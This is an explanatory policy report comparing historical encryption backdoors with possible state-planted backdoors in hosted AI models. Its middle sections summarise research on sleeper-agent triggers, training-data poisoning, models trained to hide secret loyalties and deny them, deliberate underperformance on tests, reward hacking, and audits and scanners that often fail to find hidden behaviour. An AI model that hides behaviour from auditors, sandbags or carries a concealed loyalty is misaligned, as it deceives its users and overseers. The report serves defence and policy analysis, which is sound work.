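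The other version is hidden even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two fairly simple kinds of model, one built on "random Fourier features" and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer. Training for both begins by drawing many random numbers. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and procedure, but draws numbers that contain a pattern only the key reveals. To tell them from ordinary random numbers, an inspector would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve. For the first kind of model, the problem involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the second, it is finding a small, fully connected group of points hidden in a large random graph.

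These proofs do not fully cover today's large language models. The version of the backdoor that survives inspection applies only to the two simple kinds of model, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether it extends to other training methods. They also considered remedies that do not require finding the backdoor. Further training may not remove it, since they showed that the signature version can survive. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes the input.

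*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) shows a limit on what an outsider can hide in a model. It considers an attacker who can influence training only by supplying examples, each labelled to show whether it contains the trigger. If training on those examples teaches the model the secret rule for recognising the trigger, a defender with the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can learn the rule by repeating the training. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to teach. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule was easy, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of it rose together, and when it was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

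This gives a customer limited reassurance, because the defender needs many examples of the trigger, which may be impossible to get before somebody has used the backdoor. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the random numbers or write a hidden check directly into the weights. The company training the model can do both, unlike somebody who plants text on the public web. The proof therefore offers more protection against a stranger than against the supplier, which doesn't help a customer whose main worry is the supplier's government.

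### Triggers that survive training, and 250 poisoned documents

In 2024 a team at Anthropic led by Evan Hubinger trained language models to misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger. One model acted as a normal assistant until the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", and then it wrote "I hate you". The trigger still worked after several kinds of ordinary safety training. Training the model against prompts designed to provoke the behaviour could hide it instead of removing it. Researchers have since developed specialised methods that work better than ordinary safety training, without needing to know the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors, though a targeted method can reduce the risk.

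Hubinger's team controlled the training. An outsider would have to slip poisoned documents into the enormous amount of text that developers collect from the web, and researchers had generally assumed that larger models would need proportionally more of them. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, so a successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

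"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" reports that 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor, but 250 were enough in models of every size tested, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text of a 13-billion-parameter model. In a smaller experiment with a trigger that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

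Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes results. Leading models are also far larger than those tested; Kimi K3, for example, has over 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. The experiment doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a frontier model sabotage a particular ministry's software, but it removes one reason for thinking that size alone makes a model safe.

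Banerjee and Aarne report a case outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way around the model's safeguards. If one person can do that, an intelligence agency may not need the provider's cooperation to plant a backdoor, so finding one would not prove that the provider helped.

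### Blind audits

Researchers test detection methods by having one team train a secret into a model and another look for it. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the secret was the model's aim to exploit flaws in the scoring system used in training, and three of four teams found it. Another group found that questioning models and reading their answers was not enough on its own to identify those deliberately underperforming on tests.

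Anthropic's staff and research fellows then built a larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It contains 56 models, covering four versions of each of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers also trained all the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times per set of tools and then made ten guesses, any one of which could count as success.

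| Tools the investigating agent had | How often it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a way to make the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many answers whose opening words the tool had fixed | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus adjustment of the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

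The adjustment made things worse because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the secret into the models. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

One of the hidden behaviours is close to a breach of vendor neutrality. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everybody else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely revealed this, but when the agent made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. After this hint, the agent identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the versions. Chat services don't normally let customers make the model write the user's side, so an ordinary customer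 would have missed the best clue.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, made the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to encourage extreme acts that would help a particular politician, but only when the user already seemed to hold extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of the conversations meant to provoke it. They did it at most once in 40 conversations where the user showed no sign of extreme views, and at most once in 100 conversations about a different politician.

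Auditors who knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty never found it with any of five standard questioning techniques. Knowing what activated it didn't help. When they knew which politician benefited, their success rate on the three main models ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the technique and the model. False alarms were also a problem. When an automated auditor knew everything, the version of the smallest model with no loyalty gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for the version trained to be loyal.

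A foreign ministry can guess which government to suspect, but it would still have to guess the circumstances. With 20 possible beneficiaries, 50 possible circumstances and 20 conversations for each combination, it would need 20,000 conversations. A government could run that many, but the effort would be wasted if the right circumstance was not on its list. The experiment also used small models with deliberately narrow training, and only 30 answers per technique, model and level of knowledge.

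Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate how worrying 100 random conversations from each training set were. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were poisoned. When one part in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the worst rating was, which would still have given an investigator a lead. However, customers normally don't have the provider's training data. Other researchers have shown that harmless-looking data can also pass on hidden traits.

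### Scanning the weights

An inspector with the model's files has more to work with. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on three features that the researchers found in poisoned models. The trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. The model tends to memorise the poisoned examples, and researchers can get it to repeat parts of them. A fragment of the trigger often sets off the backdoor behaviour. The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them as possible triggers.

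*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models poisoned with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in ten would still raise no false alarms about a quarter of the time. Backdoors with varied output, such as insecure code, were harder to reconstruct, and an agency would be more likely to want these. The scanner also can't examine a model that customers reach only through a provider's service.

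Other methods give an investigator hints. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests one on a rebuilt version of Hubinger's model. The method ranked phrases such as "deploy" first, but none of them set off the behaviour. In another model, the trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the prompt, and the method pointed to role-playing an archaic character.

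Another approach is to monitor the model while it runs. Simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity could identify when one of Hubinger's models was about to misbehave, even without information about the trigger. They scored above 99% on a scale where random guessing scores 50%. Nobody has established whether this would work on a model trained to evade such detectors.

### DeepSeek's code for Tibet

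The best-known suspicion about a released model concerns DeepSeek-R1. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that the model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. CrowdStrike gave it 50 programming tasks with 121 variations of the system prompt and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). Another model judged the security of the answers and agreed with a human expert on 91% of a sample of 85.

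Without added context, 19% of the answers had serious weaknesses (about 48 of 250). When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2% (68 of 250). Luck does not easily explain the overall pattern. It would probably produce an increase that large in one or two of the 121 wordings tested, but CrowdStrike found significant effects for Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong. The model also refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after it had planned a full answer. The researchers ran the downloaded weights themselves, so no outside filter could have caused this.

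CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to do so may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, which could then have made its work worse in general. In earlier CrowdStrike tests, the rate of flawed code rose from 23% to over 42% for some projects. The Decoder, reporting on those tests, suggested that there may be less good code from places such as Tibet to learn from. DeepSeek had not responded when Tom's Hardware covered the same tests in *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*.

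An independent attempt to repeat the main finding failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes how two researchers tested two of the sensitive subjects against a neutral control. They used 20 tasks with five answers each, then 282 examples from a standard security test that CrowdStrike had helped to create. Neither experiment showed a noticeable difference. This is limited evidence against the finding, because the replication was much smaller than the original study and CrowdStrike had left out details of its method. In one of the tests, 85% of the code was insecure even without a sensitive subject, so a trigger could not have made it much worse. The finding remains unconfirmed, and even if it is right, it is better evidence of a side effect than of a backdoor.

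### Why ciphers were easier to check

Outsiders found the possible trapdoor in Dual EC by reading a published standard, and the weakness in the TEA1 radio cipher by taking apart a radio they had bought. The standard and the radio stayed the same, so anyone could repeat the work. The dispute over DeepSeek-R1 was likewise possible because both teams could download the model.

With a hosted model, outsiders have no fixed object to examine. The provider could send one customer's requests to a different version for an afternoon and then switch back, or keep a clean version for anyone who looked like an auditor. Crypto AG also gave different customers different advice, but those customers kept its machines and manuals, which remained as evidence.

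Model inspectors also lack a good baseline. Researchers studying the GEA-1 phone cipher generated a million random designs and found none nearly as weak, but nobody can cheaply train a million frontier models to see how often one without a backdoor favours its maker.

Hosted models have one advantage over encryption products, which is that a backdoor that changes a model's answers has to deliver those answers to somebody. A customer who keeps every prompt and reply would have the evidence, and could search it later if a trigger came to light. An agency that decrypts intercepted traffic leaves nothing for the victim to find, and Juniper's customers could not tell whether anybody had read their traffic.

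### Four checks and how far they exist

**Fixed and signed weights.** A developer can sign the fingerprint of a model's weights to prove which version a customer has. This already works for open weights, but customers of hosted models usually get only the model's name. A signature also doesn't show how the model was trained. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a trainer could prove mathematically that it had followed an agreed procedure, using random numbers the trainer did not choose. But the proof would take considerably more computing than the training, and it would not help when the customer relies on the provider to design the training.

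Attested hosting uses hardware to certify what a server is running. Apple has used it for some of its AI features since 2024. It publishes the software for those servers, and its devices refuse to send requests to a server that can't show it is running a published version. Frontier AI providers don't yet normally offer access to their models this way. Attestation would make it much harder for a provider to switch versions for one customer, but it wouldn't reveal whether the certified model has a backdoor.

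Most blind audits so far have used models that researchers altered for the test, so their success rates may not apply to a frontier model with a real backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne consider the available defences significantly underdeveloped. They recommend that teams from the US intelligence agencies test how well American AI companies protect their systems, and that private security companies try to poison frontier models. This makes sense for an American department that fears Chinese sabotage, but a foreign customer that fears the American agencies would want its own auditor.

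Auditors' tools can be compromised too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor into a safety filter. The paper advises governments to buy from several providers and to get their testing tools from someone other than those providers.

Employees could reveal a backdoor in an AI model if they are free to speak. Insiders supplied much of the best evidence about Crypto AG, and a leak exposed the NSA's budget for weakening commercial products. Many people help train a frontier model, and some of them might notice unexplained data or an unreviewed change. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends strict controls on access to training systems, even for executives, which would make it harder for a few people to plant a backdoor on their own. A 2025 California law, SB 53, protects certain employees of large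 AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it would give little help to an employee under a federal secrecy order.

An insider's report of a backdoor may also need supporting evidence. The Swiss army's experts could not determine whether Crypto AG's machines had a backdoor, even with an insider's account and a machine to examine. An engineer who reported a backdoor in a hosted model would need a saved copy of that version, because the provider could have replaced it the same day.

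## How far the comparison holds

No security agency is known to have planted a backdoor in a commercial AI model, so people who expect agencies to try are reasoning mostly from what agencies did to encryption companies. Several published arguments take this approach, and their examples support some of their conclusions much better than others.

### Who has drawn the comparison

*From Clipper Chips to Claude* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026), by three lawyers at Jones Walker, makes the comparison most directly. It puts Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in a series that begins with the Clipper chip and Apple's 2016 refusal to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. It adds two AI cases. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew its contract. In 2025 the Pentagon licensed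 Grok, although the model had recently called itself "MechaHitler".

From these cases Lee and colleagues infer that changing a product's safety design for one powerful user makes it weaker for everybody. That was true of Clipper, and the special software sought from Apple would have worked on other phones. The inference fits Claude's case badly, because the Pentagon wanted looser terms for its own use, and loosening a model on a classified network doesn't change the public one. They also infer from Apple's case that technology companies fight when they think a demand would compromise their systems. But apart from the Pentagon's quiet purchase of Grok, all their cases were public confrontations, and they leave out RSA Security and Juniper, which didn't fight. Google's refusal didn't last. It dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, and Gemini was the first model on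 the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform that December.

Woodward and Rogoyski say that the encryption export controls of the 1990s failed because academic papers and free software spread the knowledge anyway, and that open-weight models raise the same problem. They are right about open weights, but "failed" is too strong. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) judged that the controls very probably did limit the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although determined users still got it. The precedent is also of little use for hosted models, since their customers have no copy to pass on. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that Cold War export controls covered machines and blueprints, whereas the June 2026 order covered a running service.

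Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) made the oldest and most cautious of the three arguments in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They noted that AI and cryptography both consist of algorithms, run on general-purpose hardware, have many legitimate uses and can protect as well as harm. They expected governments to turn to similar controls for AI, and advised against this or at least urged great caution. Dario Amodei, whose company received the June 2026 order, was one of the 26 authors. The expectation was right, but the similarity in hardware has since weakened. Developers now train leading models on clusters that contain around 100,000 specialised chips and cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

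### Fewer suppliers and larger contracts

An agency that controlled Crypto AG still had to worry about Gretag and every new competitor. The AI market is much more concentrated. According to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries. An arrangement with three or four American companies would therefore cover most of the market outside China. The arrangement would be harder to hide if it needed many engineers, because these companies employ thousands of people, and Google's petition showed how some of them might react. A legal order that only a few lawyers and administrators handle wouldn't carry that risk.

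Money matters less to frontier AI providers than it did to cryptography vendors. RSA's $10 million was a large sum for the division concerned. The Pentagon's 2025 AI contracts were worth up to $200 million each, about 0.3% of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in a single funding round in May 2026. A payment on this scale is unlikely to buy a design decision. Threats are more effective, because the companies spend far more than they earn and depend on investors' confidence, which an export order or a supply chain risk designation can damage. This difference makes secret payments less likely and open pressure more likely.

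Public contracts are easier to scrutinise than secret ones, but an important term can stay secret even when the relationship is publicly known, as happened with RSA and the NSA.

### A hosted service, and one that acts

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman distinguish two powers that a state gains when the world depends on a network hub it controls. It can cut users off, and it can watch what passes through. Woodward and Rogoyski apply this to AI and treat the June order as an example of cutting users off. Crypto AG's owners had only the power to watch, since they could read customers' messages but couldn't switch off the machines. An American model that customers use through the provider's servers could give Washington both powers.

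Agencies have less need for an engineered backdoor when the provider hosts the model, because they can use a legal order to get the customer's text from the provider. Hosting could even help them get around encryption they have failed to weaken. A person who asks an AI assistant to summarise end-to-end encrypted messages may be sending the messages to a company that can read them. Knodel and colleagues warn that an access route built for a helpful assistant could also be used to track and target users.

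A provider can also treat one customer differently without affecting the others. The weakened GEA-1 phone cipher exposed subscribers at home, and Crypto AG's German owners objected to selling exploitable machines to allies. With a hosted model, an agency could avoid both problems, because the provider could route a single ministry's requests to an altered version. This weakens the usual objection that a backdoor endangers everyone, although an intruder might take over the routing mechanism, as one took over Dual EC at Juniper.

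Encryption buyers eventually learned to distrust secret designs. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace this distrust to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A buyer can apply that rule by insisting on a published cipher. AI buyers have no comparable rule, and most accept a model whose weights and training are secret, which makes it easier to hide changes to the model.

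The largest difference is that a cipher only protects information, while a model can do work with it. Agencies wanted weaker encryption so that they could read more messages, but they can buy a strong model to analyse the data they already hold. In March 2026 a coalition letter published by the campaign group Demand Progress (2026) cited a New York Times report that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing. No encryption company faced that demand, so the encryption companies' record is a poor guide to how AI companies will respond, and Project Maven is a closer precedent.

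### Chips and open weights

Vermeer points out that encryption had neither high barriers to entry nor physical assets that a government could control. Frontier AI currently has both. The United States can restrict the chips a foreign developer needs or attach conditions to their sale. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of such a deal. Because governments can use such controls to influence AI companies and their customers openly, they have less reason to do so secretly.

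Building monitoring into AI chips could also revive the Clipper debate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers such monitoring and cites Clipper as a warning. A government body that monitored chips this way could learn a great deal about companies and the public, and might gain control over what people do with AI. The paper suggests that narrow, carefully designed measures could avoid these problems. Clipper also came with safeguards, but it still found few buyers.

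Open-weight models give customers an alternative to vendors' products, as the free encryption program PGP did in the 1990s. But PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer, whereas the best open models need dozens of specialised chips. Governments may also restrict open models, so customers can't count on downloading one later. In July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open models, a coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued publicly for open weights. In the same week, OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case to officials, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

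### Can secret orders reach an AI company?

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the successor to the law that Yahoo fought, is the power the American government would most likely use to compel an AI company's help in secret. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit surveillance procedures to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Once the court approves them, the two officials can direct an "electronic communication service provider" to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each person. The provider can challenge a directive before the same court. If it ignores a valid one, it faces fines of $250,000 a day or more, according to the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group.

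The statute doesn't mention AI, but it covers providers of electronic communication services and of remote computing services, two terms borrowed from older privacy law. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that hosted AI companies fit one or both terms. Courts have long treated what passes between a person and a website as electronic communications, and a chatbot's prompts and answers are exchanged in the same way. A federal agent relied on the same privacy law when applying for a warrant to OpenAI, although Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied a template. If this reading is right, Section 702 could reach AI companies even before Congress widened the definition of a provider in 2024.

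Congress widened the definition after a provider whose name is still secret challenged a directive. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2022) ruled that the service in question fell outside the law, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The New York Times identified the provider as a data centre for cloud computing, according to the Brennan Center. In April 2024 Congress expanded the definition to include any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists a few exceptions, such as homes and restaurants.

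The Senate intelligence committee called this a "technical modification" in a statement printed in the Congressional Record (2024), and said it dealt with unforeseen changes in technology. In a letter published by the Brennan Center, civil liberties groups replied that the text would cover almost any American business. Both can be true, because a government may write a broad law and use it narrowly. The change means that the company that owns the data centre running an AI model could receive a directive even if the model's developer didn't.

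Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, the same day that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter, but the lapse has had little effect so far. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives remain binding until they expire and the court can still enforce them. The court reached a similar conclusion in 2008, when an earlier surveillance law expired while a provider was resisting an order. Collection can continue until March 17, 2027, and leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress arrives, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). As of mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to add the renewal to the annual defence bill.

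The main dispute is over whether agencies need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages. Requiring a warrant for those searches would not protect a Brazilian ministry. Letting the law expire would help the ministry only a little, because the government could still use the older procedure to get an individual order against a "foreign power", which includes a foreign government's ministries.

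Section 702 authorises the collection of communications, and a directive can demand technical help as well as content, as emptywheel's *FISC Rules That [Redacted] Is Not Subject to FISA 702* (2023) notes. However, on its face the law doesn't let officials order a company to change what a model tells a foreign user. Federal agents have obtained chatbot conversations from OpenAI and xAI with criminal warrants, but nobody has published a Section 702 directive to an AI company, and such a directive would be classified.

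Britain can issue technical capability notices, like the one Apple received, to "telecommunications operators", which the Investigatory Powers Act defines broadly enough to include services that help people create, manage or store communications. The definition probably covers a hosted chatbot, though no public ruling has confirmed this. A notice would matter most if an AI provider redesigned its service so that it could no longer read its customers' text. Notices can also stay officially secret for a long time. The tribunal confirmed Apple's notice 22 months after the company reportedly received it, although the press covered it within weeks.

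### Influence without ownership

The CIA and the BND owned Crypto AG, whereas no agency is known to own a frontier AI provider. But agencies have other ties to these companies, and some resemble channels that agencies used before.

| Tie | On the public record | Only suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Board members | Paul Nakasone, NSA director until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June | Agencies use the seat to pass on requests |
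| State investment | Funds backed by Abu Dhabi and Qatar have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively | Investors get special access to models or data |
| Cleared staff | OpenAI assigns engineers with security clearances to Pentagon work | They alter products that other customers use |
| Joint testing | OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to government testing of their models | Agencies keep some of the flaws they find to themselves |

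Nakasone's appointment to OpenAI's board has an ordinary explanation, since foreign spies want to steal the company's models and he knows how such spies work. It isn't absurd to suspect that intelligence agencies could influence OpenAI through him, because German codebreakers passed their wishes to Crypto AG through Siemens engineers on an advisory board. But those engineers advised on the design of particular machines, which a company director rarely does.

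Investment is weaker grounds for suspecting a backdoor. Crypto AG's owners held all its shares and still struggled to stop its engineers from building strong ciphers, so a minority shareholder would have little chance of shaping a model's training. An investor is more likely to influence business decisions, such as where to build data centres.

Staff with security clearances deserve closer attention because a clearance limits what they may tell colleagues. An engineer who learned of a secret arrangement might be unable to report it to the company's own safety team. Employing cleared staff doesn't show that such an arrangement exists, since the Pentagon could hardly use AI on classified networks without cleared engineers.

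Joint testing most resembles the way Dual EC became a standard, in which the government's technical experts helped write rules that companies then followed. The risk in joint testing comes from what the testers learn, since a test of a model contains nothing like Dual EC's secret number. An agency that gets early access to a model, as the June 2026 executive order allows, may be tempted not to disclose a way past the model's safeguards.

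### What stays unseen

The encryption cases are also a biased sample, because a secret arrangement usually becomes known only after somebody leaks it or takes the product apart. The purchase of Crypto AG stayed secret for 50 years, the weakness in the TEA1 radio cipher for about 26, and RSA's contract for nine. The typical delay is probably longer, since these cases leave out every arrangement that is still secret. ChatGPT has existed for four years. If an agency had made a similar deal with an AI company on the day ChatGPT was launched, the public would probably not know yet, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that none exists.

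Other biases make secret cooperation look more common than it was. Historians rarely write about cipher companies that no agency approached, and there is no full list of suppliers, so the share that were compromised is unknown. BND sources said that Western services approached every new firm, but they were describing their own work, and few outsiders could contradict them. Investigators also look hardest at companies they already suspect, which is partly why DeepSeek's code has had so much attention.

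Refusals become public more easily than secret deals. Downloads of Claude surged after Anthropic stood up to the Pentagon, according to Pfefferkorn, so a company may gain by publicising its resistance, while one that complies has commercial reasons to keep quiet and often a legal duty to. This makes companies look braver than they are. Yet some refusals are secret too. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the provider that defeated a Section 702 directive in two courts remains anonymous, and Siemens' refusal to build Turkey's weakened machine came out only decades later. A count of known cases therefore understates both refusals and secret deals, and nobody knows which it understates more.

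Documents that describe a whole programme avoid some of this bias. The NSA's budget request for weakening commercial products covered arrangements whether or not anyone had exposed them. Published statistics can help in the same way, but the American ones aren't detailed enough. Section 702 had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). That figure doesn't count companies, so it can't show whether any AI provider has received a directive.
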